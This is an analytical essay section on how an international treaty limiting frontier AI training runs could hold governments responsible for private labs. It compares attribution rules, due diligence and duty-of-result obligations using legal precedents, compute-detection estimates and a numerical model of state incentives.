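Jurisdiction could still be disputed when, as in the Malaysian case, a developer from one country trains on chips in another. In their notes on research, Scher and colleagues want each state involved to be responsible for its part when a company in one country employs someone in another to operate chips in a third. The training article should include the same rule, or each government may claim that the run was the other's responsibility.

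### Who decides whether there was a breach

A breach of a duty of result is easier to prove than control over a company, but someone still has to establish the facts. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China are initially the only members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding that it had broken the agreement.

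*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text from If Anyone Builds It, has almost the same Article I but a different council. The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a majority could approve an inspection. The text is not an independent proposal, but its duties are similar enough to make the comparison useful. An accused government would find it much harder to shield its national AI champion under the companion text, so Washington and Beijing would probably prefer the MIRI version.

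The MIRI draft partly makes up for the veto. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present for medium-sized runs, and each country would keep gathering its own intelligence. A party with credible evidence of a serious violation could also take "protective actions" as a last resort, from sabotage to military strikes on data centres, without waiting for the council. These could target a "State or other actor", so they too would not depend on who owned the company. But this is dangerous, because a rival would be acting on its own judgement rather than on an agreed finding of fact.

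### Blame for a run nobody could have stopped

A duty of result could put even a conscientious government in breach. How often this would happen depends largely on the size of the forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, is probably fairly easy to find, and that finding one may become quite difficult below 100. The table combines their estimates with their assumptions about how fast the chips can train a model.

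| Number of H100 chips | Finding the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 1 day | 12 days | 4 months |

To reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP quickly, a company would need a data centre that a competent government could hardly miss. To reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, it would need only 100 chips running for four months. The complaint is therefore more serious for a strict treaty than for a lenient one. MIRI's draft tries to reduce the problem by requiring any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility, but governments would still have to find undeclared clusters.

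One answer is to separate the breach from the penalty. Every government in breach would have to halt the run, hand over or destroy the model and admit inspectors, but heavier sanctions would apply only if it had been careless or complicit. Without this distinction, a duty of result could encourage governments to keep quiet about runs they discover, which would be worse than having no duty of result.

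Space law also offers a precedent for responsibility without fault. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state must pay for damage on the ground caused by a space object that it launched, or that someone launched from its territory, even if the state was careful. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million. The satellite belonged to the state, so the case did not test responsibility for a private company. But governments have prepared for that possibility. The United States, for instance, requires companies with launch licences to carry insurance or show that they can pay for damage. It could similarly require AI developers to cover the cost of shutting down an illegal run.

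General international law also excuses a state when an event beyond its control makes compliance materially impossible. This might protect a government that had lost part of its territory to rebels, but it would probably not protect one that a company had deceived. A treaty that excused every successful deception would in effect require only due diligence.

### Whether states would accept the duty

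Governments may refuse a promise they are not sure they can keep. The Outer Space Treaty gives some reason for optimism, because the United States accepted the Soviet text of Article VI with only a minor change. According to two NASA lawyers of the time, quoted in Völkerrechtsblog, the American delegate "readily acceded" to it. But almost no private space industry existed in 1967, so the promise was easy to make. AI companies are already worth hundreds of billions of dollars and have influence in both capitals.

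The bargain would have to offer governments something in return. Under the MIRI draft, only parties may own or operate large numbers of AI chips, and countries outside the agreement would have difficulty buying them. This could persuade countries that depend on imported chips to join, but it would do less to persuade the United States or China, whose main benefit would be the other's restraint. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist, and propose starting with transparency measures.

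Negotiators could also limit the duty of result to training runs large enough for a government to detect, and require only due diligence for smaller ones. Governments would then promise a result only where they had a good chance of delivering it. This seems a realistic compromise, but it would be safe only while the most dangerous models required large runs to train.

### Thresholds and better algorithms

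That condition is already in doubt. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and that some had used far less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected it to speed up as AI did more of the research.

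In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more. Even so, a treaty that banned only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would have permitted some of the year's most capable models.

The announcement shows how quickly MIRI's limit could become too high. It does not show that the limit is too high now, because the limit is a hundred times lower. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the ability of a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched with 10²⁴ in a little over four years. At a factor of six, it would take about two and a half years.

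Outdated thresholds would weaken every kind of treaty duty, not only a duty of result, since a ban on state runs or a due diligence duty also has to define the forbidden run. But lowering the threshold puts a particular strain on a duty of result, because smaller runs are easier to hide. A treaty would need several ways to keep up:

- **Regular revision.** Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation of large developers should begin at 10²⁵ FLOP. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately for thirty days, after which the Executive Council has to agree. A government whose company was about to benefit from the old limit could veto the new one, so it would be better for a lower limit to stay in force unless the council voted to raise it.
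- **Limits on research.** The draft bans or controls research that would make training much more efficient. This addresses the cause directly, but a few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to monitor than a data centre.
- **Tests of the model itself.** McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do as well as how large their training runs were. Tests can catch an unexpectedly capable model only after at least some of the training has taken place.

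Another option is to measure pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that developers limit their progress partly by this measure. Replying in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls it an excellent research tool but warns of drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One difficulty is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. As a second trigger alongside computing power, pretraining loss could still reveal a small training run that had produced an unusually strong model. It also does not depend on ownership, so adding it would not bring back the incentive to restructure.

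### A general rule against circumvention

A duty of result covers training runs within a state's jurisdiction, but a government might still pay a foreign company to train a model in a country outside the treaty. And if a government secretly ordered a run at home, other states will want to treat it more severely than a government that a company deceived. Both situations call for rules on the government's own conduct.

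International law already has a model for a clause against evasion in Article 61 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011). Under this article, a member state is responsible if it circumvents one of its obligations by causing the organisation to commit an act that would have been a breach had the state committed it. This applies even if the organisation broke no rule of its own. During the drafting, one speaker called it "unacceptable" for states to use an organisation to do what they may not do themselves, according to the Commission's *Summary record of the 2893rd meeting* (2006).

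That last point makes Article 61 particularly suitable for AI companies, which would have no obligations under the treaty. The article also leaves attribution aside, since the state is responsible for its own act of circumvention. An AI treaty could adapt it as follows:

> A Party breaches this treaty if it circumvents a prohibition by causing a company or any other entity to do what the treaty forbids the Party to do, whether or not that entity breaks any law.

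"Causing" is easier to satisfy than "instructing" or "controlling". In the invented case of the subsidised run, the company went ahead only because the government had promised to buy the model. But according to the Commission's commentary, circumvention implies an intention to avoid the obligation, and an unintended result is not enough. The ministers would say they had expected an ordinary model. The Commission also had little state practice to draw on in 2011, so Article 61 has less authority than the 2001 rules on attribution. The clause would work best as a backstop to more specific ones.

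### Declaring state ties

Many of the ties between governments and AI companies are invisible from outside. The MIRI draft requires parties to submit a register of their large chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. A treaty could do the same for influence:

> Within 120 days after this treaty enters into force, and every 90 days after that, each Party shall declare every share, board right, loan, grant, supply of computing power, purchase commitment and official request through which its public bodies can influence a developer that trains above the monitoring threshold.

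"Public bodies" would include the Chinese cities that invested in Zhipu, and "official request" would include the NSA's approaches to American labs. Classified contracts would be the hardest to handle. The treaty could let governments declare that a contract exists, and whether it involves training, without revealing what the model is for. Some governments would no doubt leave things out, but a leaked contract would then prove a breach even if nobody could show what it had led to.

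A declared tie should not make the government responsible for the company's runs. Otherwise the clause would work like a broad attribution rule, and governments would have a reason to cut or conceal the ties they were supposed to declare.

### A presumption that the state can rebut

The evidence of a secret order is usually in the hands of the government that gave it. A rebuttable presumption would oblige that government to produce evidence of its innocence. The MIRI draft goes further on a related point, since its assumption about a developer's aim has no provision for rebuttal. For attribution, a more limited rule would be fairer:

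> If a developer carries out a prohibited run, the treaty body shall presume that the run was the conduct of any Party that had an undeclared tie to the developer in the previous two years, or that supplied a substantial part of the money or computing power for it. The Party may rebut this presumption by showing that no official ordered, encouraged or knowingly allowed the run.

In the running example, the government's one-fifth shareholding would not trigger the presumption by itself if the government had declared it. The government's loan would trigger the presumption if it had paid for much of the training run. The two-year period would stop a government from concealing a tie and ending it just before training began.

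It is difficult to prove that something did not happen, but a government could open its files on the company, let inspectors question officials and engineers, and show that the loan had been for something else. A government with real military secrets might prefer to lose the case than reveal them. That would be a drawback of the presumption, but without it every government could win by keeping its files closed. The presumption would also satisfy the International Court of Justice's demand that special attribution rules be clearly expressed.

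### A ban on helping

Some governments will be able to rebut the presumption because they really gave no order. A separate ban would cover the help they provided. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to "assist, encourage, or induce" other states to acquire nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses similar words but extends them to helping "anyone", which includes private companies. The MIRI draft lists many forms of help, including funding, procurement and hosting, but the list applies to banned research, not to training runs. A clause for training could read:

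> No Party shall assist, encourage or induce anyone, anywhere, to carry out a prohibited run if the Party knows or should know that the run is likely. This prohibition covers, in particular, providing money, chips, electricity or data, and promising to buy the resulting model.

This clause would cover all four subsidies in the invented example. The words "should know" are essential because the ministers took care not to ask how the company would meet its contract. A government could protect itself by making its support conditional on a stated limit on computing power and checking the company's records before paying. Ordinary support for AI would remain legal, so the clause would give governments little reason to withdraw from their companies.

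A clause against evasion would also cover help for training runs abroad, including in countries that had not joined the agreement. A duty of result limited to the government's own jurisdiction would not cover those runs.

### Protecting oversight

A government that tried to follow all these rules would need people inside its AI companies. As the earlier discussion of distancing showed, it might hesitate to send them if their presence could count as control. The MIRI draft makes this problem more pressing because it relies on foreign inspectors as well. If American inspectors approved a run in a Chinese laboratory and it later exceeded the limit, China might argue that the United States shared responsibility for it. A protective clause should therefore cover a state's oversight both at home and abroad:

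> Licensing, inspecting, testing, pausing or stopping training runs is not evidence that a Party controls a developer, if the Party acts under this treaty or under published rules that apply to every developer above the monitoring threshold. This protection does not cover an instruction to begin, continue or conceal a prohibited run.

Other industries already distinguish inspection from control. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, but their presence does not make the government the plant's operator. Scher and colleagues cite this practice as a precedent for permanent monitoring of data centres.

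The clause would not excuse a government whose inspectors missed a run. The government would still have breached a duty of result, and also a due diligence duty if the inspectors had been careless. But sending them would not have made its position worse, and they might have stopped the run in time.

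## The treaty options compared on a worked model and five cases

Before accepting any of these duties, a government would want to know how they would change its rivals' behaviour and what it would have to give up itself. A small model with illustrative numbers helps to compare them. Nobody has measured how much governments would give up to keep their influence over AI companies, so the results show which way each rule pushes a government but not how strongly.

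### How the model works

A government's control over an AI company, written t, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the government has no more say than it has over any other business, and at 1 it decides everything. Control is worth 100t to the government, in units that combine money, security and political advantage. The government prefers t = 0.9, because more control would drive away researchers and customers.

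The government loses 100 if other states detect a breach of the treaty. They detect half of all prohibited runs, so the expected loss from each run is 50. Much of this would be damage to its reputation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects reputational damage to be the main reason for great powers to comply, at least if they cannot shut down each other's AI development.

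The treaty can contain one or more of these rules:

- A narrow attribution rule makes the company's run the government's own from t = 0.8. A government can escape it by going from 0.9 to just below 0.8, which costs about 10.
- A broad attribution rule does the same from t = 0.3, so escaping it costs about 60.
- Under a due diligence duty, a government that did not try to prevent the run loses 40 if other states detect it, an expected loss of 20. Its control over the company makes no difference.
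- Under a duty of result, a government expects to lose 50 from any run, again whatever its control.

The model simplifies control by reducing it to a single number. A government may decide a company's budget but have no say in its research, and the test in general international law is control of the particular run. In the model, 0.8 is best understood as the level at and above which officials in practice decide whether a run goes ahead.

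### A government that plans a prohibited run

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states will be involved in future major AI projects, and treats well-resourced governments as the main threat to an agreement. So suppose the government wants a prohibited run, and the company will carry it out and hand over the model even if the government loosens its ties.

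Under the narrow rule, the government can keep its control and face an expected penalty of 50, or give up control worth 10 and lose nothing more. It gives up control, and goes ahead with the run if the run is worth more than 10. Escaping the broad rule would mean losing 60, which is more than the expected penalty of 50, so the government stays close to the company and goes ahead only if the run is worth more than 50.

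Under a due diligence duty alone, the government keeps its control and gains from a run only if the run is worth more than 20. If the treaty combines this duty with the narrow rule, the government loses 10 by separating from the company to escape attribution and still expects to lose 20 for carelessness, so the run must be worth more than 30. Under a duty of result, the run must be worth more than 50, and separation gains the government nothing.

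| Treaty rule | The government's cheapest way to cheat | The run must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow attribution | Give up a little control | 10 |
| Due diligence alone | Keep control and risk a finding of carelessness | 20 |
| Narrow attribution and due diligence | Give up a little control and risk a finding of carelessness | 30 |
| Broad attribution | Keep control and risk a breach | 50 |
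| Duty of result | Keep control and risk a breach | 50 |

With these numbers, the broad rule deters as well as a duty of result does, and only the narrow rule leads the government to separate from the company. The separation is slight, since the government keeps almost nine-tenths of the control it had.

The assumption that the company will still cooperate is more believable just below 0.8 than just below 0.3. A government that had given up two-thirds of its control might never receive the model, and it would then lose even more than 60 by escaping the broad rule.

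### A government that means to comply

Now suppose that the government doesn't want a prohibited run but thinks there is a 5% chance that the company will carry one out anyway. If the run would count as the government's own, the government expects to lose 5% of 50, or 2.5. That is too little to justify separating from the company, which would mean giving up control worth 10 under the narrow rule and 60 under the broad rule. The government would separate under the narrow rule only if it thought a run more than 20% likely, and under the broad rule it would not separate even if it were certain of one.

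The distancing argument is therefore weak for a law-abiding government with close ties to a lab it values, but stronger for one with loose ties. A government that prefers t = 0.32 would lose about 2 by loosening its ties enough to escape the broad rule, and would do so to avoid an expected loss of 2.5. But real ties are harder to adjust in such small steps. If the government could get below 0.3 only by resigning a board seat that gave it 0.1 of its control, it would lose 10 by resigning and would keep the seat.

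Safety oversight is a separate question. Suppose an independent lab has a 10% chance of carrying out a prohibited run, and the government can halve that risk by sending inspectors, at a cost of 1.

| Treaty rule | Expected cost without inspectors | Expected cost with inspectors | Do inspectors pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad attribution, with oversight as a tie | 0 | 3.5 | No |
| Broad attribution, with oversight exempt | 0 | 1 | No |
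| Due diligence | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Duty of result | 5 | 3.5 | Yes |

The due diligence figure assumes that sending inspectors is enough to meet the duty. If other states would call the government careless anyway, it would expect to lose 2 whether or not it sent inspectors.

Comparing the two broad rules shows that exempting oversight from the list of ties removes a reason for the government to stay away, but does not give it a legal reason to inspect. A clause that protects inspectors must therefore be paired with a duty of due diligence or a duty of result.

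A government may still have its own reasons to prevent the run, since a dangerous model could also harm its citizens. Under the rule that exempts oversight, sending inspectors is worthwhile if the run would do more than 20 units of harm to the government's own country. That threshold rises to 70 units if oversight counts as a tie.

### Larger penalties and better detection

A fixed penalty deters less when other states miss many breaches. Sykes and Posner say that if victims can trace only half of all harmful acts to an employer, courts should double the damages for the traced acts. By that reasoning, a run that does harm worth 50 and has a 50% chance of detection should carry a penalty of 100. If that chance fell to 10%, the penalty would have to rise to 500 to deter as much.

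That chance depends heavily on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that inspectors can still watch declared sites and track new chips even if the forbidden runs become much smaller. They expect finding hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail.

The next table gives the value a planned run must exceed under different assumptions. It keeps the penalty for carelessness at 40% of the penalty for a full breach.

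| Treaty rule | Original numbers | Penalties doubled | 90% chance of detection | 10% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow attribution | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Due diligence alone | 20 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Narrow attribution and due diligence | 30 | 50 | 46 | 10 |
| Broad attribution | 50 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Duty of result | 50 | 100 | 90 | 10 |

Heavier penalties achieve nothing under the narrow rule, because the government can still escape it at a loss of 10. Under the broad rule they help only until they reach 120. Above that, the government would rather give up control worth 60 than keep it and risk the penalty, so the distancing argument becomes correct for a government that plans to cheat. The law-abiding government faces only a 5% risk of a run, so it would distance itself only if the penalty exceeded 400 under the narrow rule or 2,400 under the broad one.

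The choice of rule hardly matters when detection is poor. If the chance of detection is 10%, no rule deters a run worth more than 10, so negotiators would gain more from improving inspections than from refining the rule's wording.

Penalties also affect oversight. Hamdani and Klement, who studied professional firms such as the accountants Arthur Andersen, found that harsh penalties on a whole firm might discourage it from monitoring for misconduct. In the model, whether higher penalties discourage oversight depends on the rule. Doubling them raises the benefit of sending inspectors to the independent lab from 1.5 to 4 under a duty of result. Under a broad rule that treats oversight as a tie, doubling them raises the loss from sending inspectors from 3.5 to 6.

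Sykes and Posner would set the penalty equal to the harm, partly because they see a case for letting a state break a treaty if it can compensate everyone it hurts and still come out ahead. This makes sense for a tariff agreement but much less sense for a treaty on training runs that might endanger everyone, since no government could compensate the rest of the world for a catastrophe. A treaty on such runs has to rely mainly on stopping them in time.

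### The chance of proving ties

So far, the model has assumed that other states that detected a run could also prove how much control the government had. In practice, proving control may be the hardest part. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists determining whether a government is behind a company's violation as an open problem.

Courts tend to look for visible signs of government control. After the 1979 Iranian revolution, Americans forced out of Iran by self-described Revolutionary Guards brought claims before a special tribunal. It usually found too little evidence that the government controlled the Guards. Kenneth Yeager won his case because the men who came for him wore insignia and took him to a hotel the Guards were using, and because the Guards later received official status. Sykes and Posner criticise this approach because a revolutionary government with great prestige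 may move people to act for it without giving them insignia. It would be just as hard to tell that an AI company was acting for the state if it was following a minister's hints.

Suppose that other states can prove control in only 10% of the cases where they detect a run. Under the narrow rule, the government then expects to lose 5 if it keeps its control. It no longer needs to separate, and goes ahead with any run worth more than 5. Separation becomes worthwhile only if the chance of proof exceeds 20%. A government that hides its ties well may therefore look exactly as it did before the treaty.

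If the treaty adds a due diligence duty to the narrow rule, the same government expects to lose 23, because other states can usually establish carelessness even when they cannot prove control. The expected loss is at least 20 however poor the evidence of control, and rises to 30 if the evidence is perfect. A broad rule alone would deter less than this combination if other states could prove the listed ties less than 40% of the time, and more if they could prove them over 60% of the time. Between those figures, which option deters more depends on how well other states can prove control.

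Shareholdings in listed companies would probably pass that test, but secret contracts would not. A duty of result does not require anyone to prove a tie between the government and the company.

Due diligence still requires evidence of what the government failed to do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a way to make that evidence easier to get. With good communication channels, one could reasonably expect a host government to discover a violation on its own territory before an international inspectorate does, and to report it. If foreign inspectors found the violation first, the host government would have to explain why it had not found and reported it.

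### Five labs

In each of the following cases, a lab has carried out a prohibited run and other states have detected it. The first four runs took place in the government's own country. In the fourth case, an official asked for the run.

| Lab | Narrow attribution | Broad attribution | Due diligence | Duty of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned company | Breach if officials brought about the run | Breach | Breach unless the government took reasonable precautions | Breach |
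| Private lab with a passive 5% state stake | No breach | Depends on the ownership threshold | Depends on precautions, not on the stake | Breach |
| Private lab on a classified contract | Breach if the contract called for the run | Breach if the treaty lists contracts | Probably a breach, because officials follow the work | Breach |
| Private lab acting on an informal request | Breach, if others can prove the request | Breach, if others can prove the request or a listed tie | Breach, even without proof of the request, if precautions were poor | Breach |
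| Lab training in a country outside the treaty | Breach if the home government directed the run | Breach if the home government has a listed tie | Breach only if the duty follows companies abroad | No breach if the duty stops at the border |

The owner of the state-owned company can escape the narrow rule by leaving the decision to the managers, which is roughly what a move from 0.9 to just below 0.8 means. But the owner would find it harder to deny that it should have known. In the *Zafiro* case of 1925, which Sykes and Posner describe, a tribunal held the United States responsible after the crew of a supply ship looted property in the Philippines. The officers knew that the local police had left but let the crew go ashore anyway. A government that lets its own company buy enough chips for a prohibited run without asking questions is in a similar position.

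The 5% stake may give the government control of only 0.02, worth 2. If the treaty listed stakes of this size as ties, even a law-abiding government would sell, to avoid an expected loss of 2.5. It would get its money back from the buyer and lose almost no influence. The sale would do little harm to safety and no good, but other countries might mistake it for a sign that the treaty was working.

A classified contract is worth much more. Suppose it gives the government control of 0.6, so the government would lose 30 by giving it up to escape the broad rule. If other states have a 30% chance of proving what the contract covers, a government that plans a run expects to lose only 15 by staying, so it keeps the contract and relies on secrecy. Some lawyers would widen attribution for this kind of case. *Russia the Wagner Group and the Issue of Attribution* (Maddocks, 2021) proposes reading the rule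 on private bodies that exercise governmental authority more loosely, so that states answer for companies to which they delegate combat. By analogy, a lab that trained a military model for a defence ministry might be doing the state's work even if nobody had ordered the particular run, though other states would still have to learn what the contract said.

The informal request is the clearest example of conduct that a rule covers but does little about in practice. Even the narrow rule covers it, but the chance of proof is 10%, so the expected loss is only 5. Under a duty of result, the expected loss is 50 because liability no longer depends on proving the request.

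The ranking reverses for the lab abroad. If moving the run to a country outside the treaty costs 5, a duty of result that applies only within a state's territory deters only runs worth less than 5. Attribution has no such limit, since a state answers for its own conduct wherever it takes place. Extending the other duties to a state's companies abroad would close much of the gap, as would the ban on helping anyone carry out a prohibited run.

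Such a lab would also need chips, which the draft by Scher and colleagues would keep out of such countries. It also obliges parties to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop dangerous development there. These measures could make the run impossible as well as unlawful, but only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include export controls on AI chips.

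### Jinks on clearer duties

The choice between wider attribution and stronger duties is an old one in international law. Lawyers distinguish primary rules, which tell states what to do, from secondary rules, which determine when a state is responsible for a breach and include the rules on attribution. In *State Responsibility for the Acts of Private Armed Groups*, Jinks (2003) argued that governments that want states to behave differently should generally change the primary rules.

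Jinks was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States justified its war in Afghanistan partly by treating al-Qaeda's attacks as those of the Taliban government, which had sheltered the group. It did not try to show that the Taliban had helped to plan the attacks or known about them. NATO and other international bodies supported the American position. Jinks concluded that the test for attribution might be shifting from control towards mere support, and thought this would backfire.

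He objected partly because such a rule covers too much. States would hesitate to support opposition movements they had little control over, such as the African National Congress in the 1980s, because they might have to answer for whatever the movement did. He expected this to affect powerful countries such as the United States most, since they support the most groups. The rule might also have made Yemen, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Sudan and the Philippines responsible for al-Qaeda, which would have made it harder to build a coalition against the group.

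The same rule could also protect the wrong people. If terrorists acted for a state, they might claim to be lawful soldiers or plead the state's immunity from civil suits. Similarly, an AI company whose run counted as an act of its government might argue that foreign courts had no power over it. The argument might well fail, because immunity has its own legal tests, but a treaty with a broad rule should expressly exclude it.

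Jinks preferred to define more clearly what states must not do for terrorists, and what happens if they do it. His example was the Northern Alliance, the Afghan forces that fought alongside the United States. If they committed atrocities, the United States might be accountable under its own duty to "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions, without anyone having to treat the Afghan fighters as American agents.

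The case for clear duties is stronger for AI than it was for terrorism. He admitted that the weak point in his proposal was that states could not agree on what terrorism is. A prohibited run is easier to define because negotiators can set a limit on computing power, even if they have to keep lowering it.

Jinks's main objection was to changing general rules that apply in every field of international law. That objection is weaker against an attribution rule in an AI treaty, which would apply only to that treaty and so would not make anyone responsible for rebels or terrorists. His warning about discouraging support still holds, although in the model it applies mainly to governments that have loose ties or fear heavy penalties.

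Perez-Leon-Acevedo (2025), in *Rethinking Attribution Standards for State Responsibility Concerning Mass Atrocities*, still calls attribution contested, particularly where states use proxies.

### Attribution for deliberate breaches

A treaty with a duty of result could still use attribution to distinguish a government that cheated from one that a company deceived. Other states would want to know which had happened before deciding whether to trust the government again.

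Suppose that in the model a government loses 100 for an ordinary breach of the duty of result and 200 for a breach that its officials ordered. If other states have a 10% chance of proving the order, a government that plans a run expects to lose 55 instead of 50. This adds only a little deterrence, but it does not raise an honest government's expected loss as long as the evidence is reliable. Better evidence would help only a little more, because once the chance of proof passed 20%, the government planning the run would give up control worth 10 to escape the narrow rule. Its expected loss therefore could not rise above 60.

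This supports a narrow rule for the more serious charge. Under a broad rule, a government could count as a deliberate violator just because it owned some shares, which would be unfair and would again give it a reason to sell them.

Penalties on states may have little effect on an unaccountable leader. Sykes and Posner see a possible role here for individual criminal liability under international law, although its effect depends on how likely the leader thinks he is to escape punishment. An AI treaty could make it a crime for an official to order a prohibited run. Few presidents would expect to stand trial, but a secret run requires many subordinates, and they might hesitate.

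### What the United States and China would want

Each government might prefer strict rules for its rival and lenient ones for itself. Since the treaty would bind both, they have to compare outcomes when each has the same freedom. Suppose a secret run is worth 25 to the government behind it and causes the other a loss of 40. Under the narrow rule, each gives up 10 to escape attribution and goes ahead. Each gains 25 from its own run and loses 40 from the other's, so after subtracting the 10 it gave up, each ends up 25 worse off. Under a duty of result, neither goes ahead, and both avoid that loss.

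This gives both governments a reason to accept a strict duty, if each expects the other to obey it. But Scher and colleagues predict that at first China will assume the United States is hiding chips, and the United States will assume the same about China. They also say the two main threats to the agreement are covert state-backed projects inside it and countries outside it.

States negotiating a broad attribution rule would argue over which ties to companies it should count. A rule that counted public shareholdings could cover Zhipu, which has investors backed by three Chinese cities, but probably none of the leading American developers. One that counted defence contracts could cover the four American companies that won them in 2025. China and the United States could each propose a list that mainly affected the other and defend it as a matter of principle.

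Even a balanced list could have unequal effects. If one government could replace two-thirds of the control it gives up with informal influence, and the other could replace none, the first would lose 20 instead of 60 by escaping the broad rule. It would cut its formal ties and go ahead with any run worth more than 20, while its rival would still need a run worth more than 50. Washington and Beijing would each suspect the other of having this informal influence.

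A duty of result avoids the argument about ties, but makes detection more important. If other states would discover 70% of prohibited runs in one country and 30% in the other, the same duty deters runs worth up to 70 in the first and only 30 in the second. The more open country would therefore insist on inspections. Public information would not be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and has located the facilities for only 15% of the total.

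Under a duty of result, a country with more labs expects to lose more, even if its government is honest. If each lab has a 5% risk of a prohibited run, a country with five labs expects to lose 12.5, compared with 5 for a country with two. The United States might therefore ask for lighter consequences for governments that have supervised their labs well, especially if it has more private developers to watch.

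Due diligence would probably be the easiest duty for the United States and China to accept, since neither government would have to guarantee what a company does. It would still require the United States to supervise frontier training by law, which the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing. China could issue the necessary orders faster, but other countries would find it harder to check whether Chinese officials enforced them.

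The capability gap could lead either government to value a secret run at more than 50. Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead. A government that is behind may see a secret run as a way to catch up, and one that is ahead may fear losing its lead while both sides keep to the limit.

Both governments would also want a way out of any treaty they signed. Finke recommends letting a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre took to build. If a government would lose 70 by leaving, a duty of result cannot deter a run worth more than 70, however heavy the penalty for a breach, because the government can leave instead. But leaving requires notice, which gives the other parties four months to respond, whereas a secret run would give them no warning.
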